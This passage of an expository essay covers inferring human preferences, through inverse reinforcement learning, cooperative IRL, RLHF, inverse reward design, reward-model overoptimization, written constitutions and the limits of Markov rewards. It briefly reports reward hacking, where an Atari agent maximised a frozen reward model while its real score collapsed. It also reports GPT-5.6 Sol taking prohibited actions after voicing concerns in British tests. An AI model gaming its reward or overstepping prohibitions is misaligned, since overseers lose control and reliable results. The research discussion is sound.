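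Even the good result can guarantee very little. Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ when the discount factor is wrong. For a driver with three options at each junction and rewards of at most one point, $D$ is at most 0.24 if the method assumes a discount factor of 0.49 and the true value is 0.5. If it assumes 0.98 and the true value is 0.99, the bound for the same driver is 300.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and then tried a series of behavioral models, ranging from nearly optimal play to the imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the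 program located the pad, with no sudden failures. However, the unknown reward was only one number, and the researchers could steadily improve the model because they already had the imitation to adjust it toward. Someone studying real commuters would not know which way to adjust the model.

Better predictions are not a reliable guide to that direction either. In their post on human values, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A program that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 days out of 100 correctly. A program that identifies the goal but gets some detail of the person's planning slightly wrong could easily do worse. The difference would show only when a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the person would take it and the first program would predict that they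 would continue the boring task.

### Putting the errors into the model

A program can infer people's mistakes and preferences together if it is given the kinds of mistakes people make. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described a program that allowed for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. In one scenario, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe by a route that passes a donut shop, and ends up in the donut shop. A standard program would infer that the person prefers donuts, while theirs could also infer that the person had meant to eat at the cafe and hadn't foreseen the temptation. Human subjects who were shown the same kind of behavior explained it by similar failings.

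In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After she has waited six days, a program that allows only for random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A program that also allows for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present never assigns this a high probability, because she could care about the paper and still delay.

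Chan and colleagues tested this approach more systematically on simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. But in many cases the program did much better than with the Boltzmann model if it assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

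Chan and colleagues were also surprised to find that biased behavior can be more informative than rational behavior. In a simulated merge, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they cared about speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the program about half the information it needed to distinguish four possible rewards. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. To use this effect, the program needs a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for real drivers.

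In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. Their planner was a neural network that started out close to rational and then adapted to the behavior of simulated people across many related tasks. This improved very little on assuming Boltzmann rationality. According to Chan and colleagues, Shah's team attributed the result to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact method. Hong and colleagues conclude more broadly that biases are difficult to learn without some prior knowledge of them.

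### Beliefs and preferences together

Economists avoid the problem of false beliefs mostly by assuming that people's beliefs about what their actions will lead to match the real probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. This rules out in advance the drivers who overestimate left turns. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong and note that many methods rely on it implicitly, because they take the probabilities from recorded data and treat them as the person's own.

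Economists want it because behavior provides too little data to determine what a person believes. In the town with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, a complete record of behavior supplies 2,000 independent numbers. A full description of a driver's beliefs could require three million, one for every combination of junction, turn and next junction. Even if the driver's beliefs were much simpler, the observer would still have far more unknowns than data.

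An observer who already knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could work out what servers must believe about the effect of serving in one direction or another. They concluded that distorted beliefs led the players to serve suboptimally. Driving has no agreed score, so an observer would have to establish the drivers' preferences before inferring what they believe about left turns. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on separating false beliefs from a limited ability to plan.

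Some false beliefs disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like or how things work, such as a newcomer trying out routes to the office. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

The first kind of learner is guaranteed only to improve, meaning that its average loss per choice shrinks toward zero. An observer can predict the best action by assuming it is whatever the learner did last. If the learner's total loss has a limit, the observer's total loss is at most one point higher. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better the best action is than the rest, however long the observer watches. For example, a newcomer may settle on the same route whether it is faster than the others by one minute or by ten.

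The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that gradually approach the truth. It keeps taking worse options sometimes, and takes bad ones less often than mediocre ones, so its long-run choice frequencies also show how much the options differ in value. Learning about the reward therefore depends on the very detailed assumption that people's mistakes follow a particular formula.

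Both results also assume that the learner learns. A driver who wrongly believes that left turns are slow may avoid them and so never discover the mistake. Years of avoiding left turns would then look like a settled preference.

### Subjects with instructions

Researchers can't check an inference about a real driver against the driver's true reward, because nobody knows what it is. Language models offer a partial substitute, since an experimenter can tell them what to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three models written personas that specified how much to care about their own earnings, a partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. The models played three games in which these aims conflict, including one about sharing a resource that can run out.

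The inference program estimated the preferences together with several possible failings: inconsistency, discounting the future, looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous move, and choosing at random. Overall, its preference estimates correlated with the instructed preferences at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Estimating preferences and failings together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning. A version fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner given the instructed preferences.

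The exceptions are harder to interpret. For a persona told to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.88 in another, but only 0.42 in the game about the shared resource. Perhaps the models didn't follow their instructions in that game. They may also have cared about the environment but managed the resource badly, in a way the list of failings didn't cover, so that the program mistook the error for a weaker preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the experimenters knew for certain only what the models were told to prefer, not what they did prefer. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making.

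### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in their theorems. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The theorems apply to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will make it possible to infer preferences. The result about getting only the kind of bias right gives this hope some support, at least in simulation.

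One such assumption, that people's choices reflect their wants better when they have accurate information, would settle the case of the left turns. Suppose the car displays the true time for each route. If drivers dislike left turns, 25% will still take route A. If they only thought the turns were slow, they will now value A at −2.0 and B at −2.4, and 60% will take A. A skeptic could still say that the display changed what the drivers want, or that they obey screens against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems guarantee that some such explanation will always fit the drivers' behavior. Hardly anyone would believe it, and a program can also give it little weight if someone builds in the assumption about accurate information.

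Giving people accurate information doesn't always reveal whether their behavior is a mistake or a preference. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does in a wide range of situations, real and imagined, so no amount of behavioral data will count against it. Most people who know something about addiction would still hesitate to offer him a cigarette. Similarly, some drivers speed when angry, even though they know exactly how dangerous it is, and regret it by the time they get home. They have no false belief for a display to correct.

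For such cases the program would need an assumption about which of a person's conflicting impulses to count, and people agree much less about that. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles, for which experts disagree about what is rational. Their subjects also disagreed, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. If a program took its standard of error from people like these, it could class the same choice as a mistake or not depending on whose judgments it used and what they had just read.

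## Do comparisons, corrections and written instructions reveal more than demonstrations?

A commuter driving to the station is trying to catch a train, so anything an observer learns about what the commuter wants is a by-product. The commuter could also say "I hate waiting at that crossing", choose between two recorded rides, or grab the wheel when a self-driving car takes a wrong turn. Some of these methods reveal things that no amount of ordinary driving could. With all of them, the observer still has to assume something about how people's words and choices relate to what they want.

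### Making coffee for an audience

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people act directly on what they want, even when this is a slow way to communicate it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this weakness with a person who wants coffee at eight every morning. Asking a robot for it is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days until the robot infers the preference.

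Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently doesn't show where the backup supplies are, or what to do about a pot that has sat on the heating plate too long. A good teacher would cover both, and a good pupil might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. (They mention another problem, which is easier to fix. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would go and get coffee for itself, when its aim should be for the person to have some.)

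Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the task as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights on minutes and schools. The person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values and updates that prior by watching the person. Because the robot receives the person's actual reward, the robot benefits from learning and the person benefits from teaching, without a separate bonus for either.

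In their small example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected this would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

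More generally, starting with two staples gives a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and starting with one of each gives 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A perfect demonstrator would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to stop giving perfect demonstrations, because imperfect ones can teach more.

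They confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. In their example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration designed to teach also visited the other good area. A robot using maximum entropy IRL lost less reward after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

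### What the game assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can do as well as possible using only the current state and the robot's current beliefs about $\theta$. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. But the standard here is the best the two could do if they had agreed on a complete plan before the person learned $\theta$. The paper calls it "clearly infeasible" to program both players in this way.

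Without such an agreement, the robot can misread the person. A robot that expects to be taught will take two staples to mean that $\theta$ is below 0.45. But if the person wasn't thinking about the robot, $\theta$ could be 0.49, which the robot has ruled out.

The game also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ never changes, which is doubtful for the driver who speeds when angry and regrets it at home. The assumption that the person is perfectly rational is less essential. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes it and also reduces the computation exponentially. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets the behavior as teaching.

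Leike and colleagues point out that the results depend on the quality of the prior. If the prior assigns zero probability to a school penalty, the robot will never infer one, even if the commuter clearly avoids the school. Somebody still has to write down what people might care about, although not how much they care about each thing.

### Which of these two rides?

Asking which of two options is better requires no agreed plan and little effort. The usual behavioral model for the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If option A has reward $r_A$ and option B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

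$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\kappa = 1$. Suppose 80% of passengers prefer a ride with gentle braking to one with firm braking, and 60% prefer firm braking to hard braking. The formula puts gentle ahead of firm by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points and firm ahead of hard by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Gentle is then 1.79 points ahead of hard, so the formula predicts that 86% of passengers will prefer gentle to hard, which we can check by asking them.

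People can compare rides they couldn't produce themselves. Comparisons therefore suit the student passengers who preferred more cautious driving than their own, and they also let Waymo use raters who had never driven the recorded routes.

Comparisons can also reveal preferences about things that people don't control. Under the old timetable, we couldn't tell from commuters' routes which one hated waiting at the level crossing and which one read the news there. But an interviewer can describe two trips along the lane, one with a wait and one without, and ask which is better. The first commuter loses five points by waiting, so the formula predicts that they will choose the trip without a wait more than 99% of the time. The second will choose at random.

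This works only if the commuters answer according to how they experience the trips. Someone who enjoys the news at the barrier might still choose the shorter trip because it seems the sensible answer.

### From answers to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version, which repeats three steps:

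1. The agent performs the task, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the current learned reward.
2. The program selects pairs of short segments of the agent's behavior, and people choose the better one in each pair.
3. The program updates the reward model, usually a neural network, to fit the people's choices.

The last step looks for the network $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, by maximizing

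$$\sum \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\right)}}$$

For a chatbot, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

Maximum entropy IRL fits its weights in much the same way. In RLHF the recorded choices are judgments instead of turns at junctions, but the program still infers a reward using a model of behavior. That model assumes that raters choose the better option more often, and that how often depends only on the difference in reward. Leike and colleagues accordingly treat IRL as one kind of reward modeling, with demonstrations as the feedback. Direct preference optimization, a later shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

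The impossibility theorems about distinguishing mistakes from preferences also apply to RLHF, since a rater's answer is a form of behavior. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the comparisons don't show whether the raters value confidence or failed to notice the error.

Leike and colleagues base their case for the method on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, given that most humans learn what others want. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't drive can still tell a smooth ride from a rough one. If the second assumption holds, people can train a machine to do things they can't do themselves.

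### A written reward as a clue

A hand-written reward, even a bad one, is also evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer develops a self-driving car in a town without schools, using a reward that subtracts one point per minute. A penalty for passing schools wouldn't change how the car drives there, so the written reward is no evidence about how large that penalty should be. In the next town, a lane past a school takes 11 minutes and the main road takes 12. A car that follows the reward literally takes the lane to save a minute. If the car instead treats the reward as a clue to what the designer wants, the penalty could be perhaps anywhere from zero to five points. The lane would then score between −11 and −16, and the main road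 −12. A cautious car takes the main road, which could be one point worse than the lane but avoids the risk of being four points worse.

Suppose instead that the development town had a school on the fastest route. If the designer watched the car drive past it every day without changing the reward, that would be good evidence that the designer didn't mind.

According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method models designers as likely to choose a reward that, in the training environment, produces good behavior by their own true standard. This assumption fits the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found among driving researchers. The method doesn't help with features the program can't represent. For example, a car that has no way of recognizing schools can't be cautious about them.

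In experiments, inverse reward design reduced harmful side effects and reward hacking. But a car that is cautious in this way will sometimes avoid things its designer would have been happy with.

### Grabbing the wheel

People can also correct a car while it drives. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a person sees a simulated car's predicted path for the next second and takes over with a game controller if it leads to trouble. The program records that the person preferred their own steering and acceleration to the car's. It assumes the same preference would hold at the next four points along the predicted path, so one correction produces several comparisons.

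Cai and colleagues tested the system in heavy simulated traffic. Training took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them controlled by a person. The car then completed 76% of its test drives. Behavior cloning completed none, even after learning from 20,000 steps of human driving. The best of the other methods that used human help completed 46%, and human drivers completed 95%.

Corrections were more useful than demonstrations here largely because they came where the car was about to go wrong. Performance peaked when the researchers applied each correction to four future points and fell when they applied it to more, because the right response to a danger one second away may be wrong once the car has moved.

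The method treats every intervention as correct. A nervous passenger who grabs the wheel whenever a truck comes near would teach the car to avoid trucks, even if the passenger wouldn't want that on reflection. The test also measured whether the car arrived safely, which everyone wants, so it is weak evidence of how well corrections convey preferences that differ between people.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

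A program that can ask questions can ask about whatever it is most uncertain about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this to a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. Someone demonstrating the task might carefully steer the cup around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to another person. Standard methods would infer that the distance to the other person matters little, and would then have to use their first questions to undo that inference.

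Merker and colleagues instead use the demonstrations to sort the features into groups:

| What the demonstrations suggest | What the program assumes before asking |
|---|---|
| The person controlled this feature consistently | Keep the inferred weight |
| The feature matters, but the person controlled it poorly | Discard the inferred weight and treat any value as possible |
| The feature is irrelevant to the task | The weight is probably close to zero |

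A language model helps identify the irrelevant features. The program then shows the person pairs of movements to compare, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. Most of the uncertainty is about the poorly demonstrated features, so most of the questions are about them. The program can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

In two simulated tasks, the new starting point improved the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question-asking. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the demonstrator had neglected two features.

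Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each version of the method. The new starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together than separately. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. People who answered questions reported much less physical effort than a separate group that had physically guided a robot, but the two groups did not differ significantly in reported mental effort.

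The study tested how well people could convey a goal the researchers had given them, such as keeping the cup upright and away from the laptop. The researchers also told the program which features the demonstrations had neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify those features itself.

Focusing people's attention also has a drawback. In some of the simulations, the versions with explanations improved quickly and then leveled off or got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about the neglected feature by itself, but not how to balance it against the others. In the school example, they would show that a commuter prefers to avoid the school, but not how many minutes the commuter would give up to do so. One participant similarly complained of not knowing how much to prioritize the named feature.

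### What raters don't notice

Most raters don't get such help in directing their attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a close vote between two options can mean either that they are almost equally good or that the difference is hard to see. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses the first option is

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the rater would recognize after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much of it gets through in practice, and $\eta$ is any habitual bias, such as favoring longer answers. With no bias, a difference of 0.4 points that everyone notices ($\beta = 1$) gives a 60–40 split. So does a difference of 4 points that almost nobody notices ($\beta = 0.1$). The Bradley–Terry model puts the difference at 0.4 points in both cases.

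Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose ride A is the best and ride C the worst, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Raters prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, A to C by 60% to 40%, and B to C by 88% to 12%. If they compare each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so a car trained on them would imitate B. More votes in the same proportions would make the program more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

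This particular problem is detectable, because no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Xing found significantly more than chance would produce, so a single score for each chatbot cannot fully explain the votes. But the inconsistency was small, and it could also come from combining voters with different tastes or questions on different subjects.

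A bias that affects every comparison equally is harder to detect. If raters consistently give extra credit for a confident tone, a single set of scores can fit their votes perfectly, and those scores will include the extra credit. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the reward model has learned what people would want on reflection.

Collecting more votes can't separate reward, attention and bias, but other measurements might. In a visual test with a known right answer, 25 people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Decision times therefore give some information about how much the options differ, which a single choice doesn't. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record these times already. But judging two bars on a screen is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice, and a quick answer about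 advice may only mean that the rater didn't check it.

Leike and colleagues propose giving raters AI assistants. To judge a novel, for example, a rater could use one assistant to summarize the plot and another to check the grammar. People would train the assistants by the same method, since the assistants' tasks are easier to judge. It is an open question whether the assistants' errors would grow or shrink from one stage to the next.

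### When the score is too persuasive

An error in a reward model matters more once an agent optimizes it. Developers usually limit how far RLHF can change a language model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the objective, for a single prompt, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}[\,r(z)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(z)$ is the reward model's score for answer $z$, $\pi_0$ is the original language model, and the KL term measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from it. A small $\lambda$ allows strong optimization. The solution is

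$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

so training multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its score.

Suppose the score $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$ is a weighted mixture of the true quality $q$ and an irrelevant property $s$ that raters happened to like. Gans's proposition is that the exponential then amplifies both parts. As $\lambda$ shrinks, a small advantage in $s$ can outweigh a large disadvantage in $q$.

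Gans gives an example with three possible answers and $\alpha = 0.6$:

| | Original probability | True quality $q$ | Irrelevant property $s$ | Score $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Answer 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Answer 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks sound on the original model's answers because it ranks the two common ones correctly and is wrong only about Answer 3, which appears one time in fifty. The average quality before training is 0.743. With the strongest possible optimization, the model always gives Answer 3 and the quality falls to 0.4.

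Working out the values in between shows why the problem is easy to miss:

| Strength of optimization | Frequency of Answer 3 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4% | 0.82 |
| $\lambda = 0.04$ | 6% | 0.86 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 23% | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 69% | 0.55 |
| $\lambda$ close to 0 | almost 100% | 0.40 |

At first, training on the flawed score makes the answers better. A developer who stopped at $\lambda = 0.04$ would have a good model and little reason to distrust the reward model. The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, even after the answers start getting worse.

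Gans chose these numbers as an illustration, so they aren't evidence of how common such answers are in practice. But the same thing has happened in experiments. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 result from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. ChatGPT's goblins are a milder example.

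One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons while the agent trains, so that people can mark down each new trick. This works for tricks that people notice, but if Answer 3's faults take an hour to find, hurried raters will keep rewarding it however many comparisons they make.

### Can people write the goal down after all?

A taxi driver can follow the instruction "Take the quiet way, I've got a headache" because the driver already knows what makes a road quiet and why that matters. A route planner that needed a weight for every feature could not use it. Language models can use such instructions because they can infer much of what the speaker leaves unsaid, and developers now train them partly on written descriptions of how they should behave.

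Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, introduces a long document of this kind and calls it a crucial part of training. Claude, Anthropic's language model, uses the document to produce training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that follow it and "rankings of possible responses". The rankings serve the same purpose as the human comparisons in RLHF, but a model that has read the principles makes them instead of a human rater. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* describes another use, in which Claude criticizes and revises its own responses.

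Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but it mostly explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants. Anthropic argues that a model will handle new situations better if it has learned general principles. This is similar to the argument for inferring a reward instead of copying a policy. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's responses may not always live up to the document.

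In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to the magazine THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Ranking goals avoids some of the trouble with assigning them weights, since no amount of progress on a task can make up for a loss of human control. But a person or a model still has to judge what counts as a loss of control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn to follow the code.

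For particular tasks, developers can write a grading rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth. A grader, often another language model, checks each answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. Waymo's raters scored driving paths with such a rubric. Rubrics let developers reward qualities that are hard to compute, such as clarity. But developers again have to set the weights by hand, and an agent can still exploit anything the grader overlooks.

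### Knowing what people value

The success of these methods raised the question of whether older writing about AI risk had exaggerated how hard human values are to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published in October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that some of that writing had. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stressed that human values are too complex to write into a machine's goal. Yet GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, could judge ordinary moral situations about as sensibly as most people. Barnett concluded that an approximate description of human values was easier to obtain than the older argument implied, since a model that nobody considered dangerous already contained one.

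The hand-written driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked support Barnett's point. A current language model would not make that mistake, even if nobody gave it a numerical value for a crash.

Barnett's critics answer that understanding values is different from pursuing them. They had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to know what people want, as a skilled con artist does, but they think the hard part is making the machine pursue it. Barnett accepts the distinction and explicitly denies accusing the institute of having thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. Barnett claims only that *specifying* those values turned out to be easier than expected. So the two sides disagree partly about what the older argument was, and better language models can't settle that.

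There is good evidence that a model can recognize a rule without obeying it. In the British tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took prohibited actions after raising concerns about them, so it had evidently recognized the rule.

A developer could try to close the gap by using the model's good judgment as the reward for training, which is roughly what Anthropic does with Claude's rankings. But the judgment then has to stay accurate while a model is being trained to score well on it. A judge that agrees with people about nearly all ordinary answers may still be wrong about a rare one, and in Gans's example a rare error was enough. Critics of Barnett also argue that an approximate description of human values may be good enough for an assistant that answers questions, but not for a system that searches hard for whatever scores best.

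Good general judgment also isn't enough for a car to work out what a particular passenger wants. A language model can predict that most people dislike waiting at level crossings, but not that this commuter likes to read the news there, unless the commuter mentions it or somebody asks.

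## Are human values the kind of thing a reward function can express?

Even if a program had identified which of the commuter's habits are mistakes, asked about the level crossing, and found the one reward function that fits, that function might still fail to describe the commuter's values. A reward function gives each step a number and adds the numbers up over time, and values may not take that form.

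### The reward hypothesis

Most reinforcement learning research assumes that a reward function can express goals. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test the hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must write a reward that makes Bob, a learning agent, do it. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The reward has to be Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state and action. For each of the three kinds of task, they prove that some tasks have no such reward.

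Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's position. The problem is easiest to see if the robot sometimes slips and could end up on any square. For "always east" and "always north" both to be optimal, east and north must each be a best move on every square. But then a robot that zigzags between east and north also makes a best move every time, so it scores just as well.

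Another of their examples has the same structure as the following commute. A commuter who likes variety wants to go out by one route and come home by the other, and doesn't care which is which. Let $o_L$ and $o_M$ be the rewards for going out by the lane and by the main road, and $h_L$ and $h_M$ the rewards for coming home by them. Then

$$(o_L + h_M) + (o_M + h_L) = (o_L + h_L) + (o_M + h_M)$$

The left side adds the scores of the two kinds of day the commuter likes, and the right side adds the scores of the two kinds the commuter dislikes. Since the sums are equal whatever numbers a designer picks, the two liked days can't both score higher than both disliked days.

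Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward function could express some of the tasks. The share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people care about, so this is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also supply an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, so a designer can at least check.

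One of their lesser-known theorems matters more for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It shows that a task can have a correct reward in each of two environments even though no single reward is correct in both. The main argument for inferring a reward was that it would still apply when the environment changed, but for some goals no Markov reward can do that.

### Adding memory

A reward function can accommodate the commuter who likes variety if the state also records which way the commuter went out. The designer can then give a point for coming home by the lane after a morning on the main road, and no point for doing so after a morning on the lane. The state can also be extended for a passenger who wants to arrive at the same time every day. It has to include the time of day, because the car should hurry after a wait at the barrier and drive more slowly otherwise.

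In principle, memory is enough for any goal that gives a number $u$ to each complete history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that one can simply define the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ as the amount it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

However, this reward depends on everything that has happened so far. Remembering one choice between two routes doubles the number of states, and remembering the last ten multiplies it by 1,024.

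Including more of the past in the state makes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) harder. Even perfect data from one environment leave one number undetermined for every state, and a longer memory creates more states. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a reward function that can depend on the whole history can always fit a person's behavior by giving one point for exactly what they did and nothing for any other sequence.

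### Five conditions

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, and among gambles whose outcomes are histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

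| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, if nothing ranks one against the other |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Preferring the lane to the main road, the main road to the detour, and the detour to the lane |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both choices doesn't change which is better | Staying under a limit on an average |
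| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the one in the middle | Giving one aim absolute priority |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Coming home a different way |

The fifth condition is new, and it is what allows the reward to do without memory. Together with the others it implies that

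$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, a first step can shrink the difference between two ways of continuing but can't reverse it. For the commuter who likes variety, the morning's route does reverse it.

Limits on an average cause a problem that memory can't fix. Suppose a car's owner wants the shortest average trip, provided that no more than half of all trips pass the school. The main road takes 12 minutes and avoids the school, while the lane takes 11 minutes and passes it. The owner prefers the main road, because always taking the lane would break the limit. Now suppose a coin flip each morning decides between the chosen route and a 14-minute detour that also avoids the school. The average trip is 13 minutes with the main road and 12.5 minutes with the lane.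 Exactly half the trips in the second case pass the school, which is within the limit, so the owner now prefers the lane. Mixing the same detour into both options has reversed the owner's preference.

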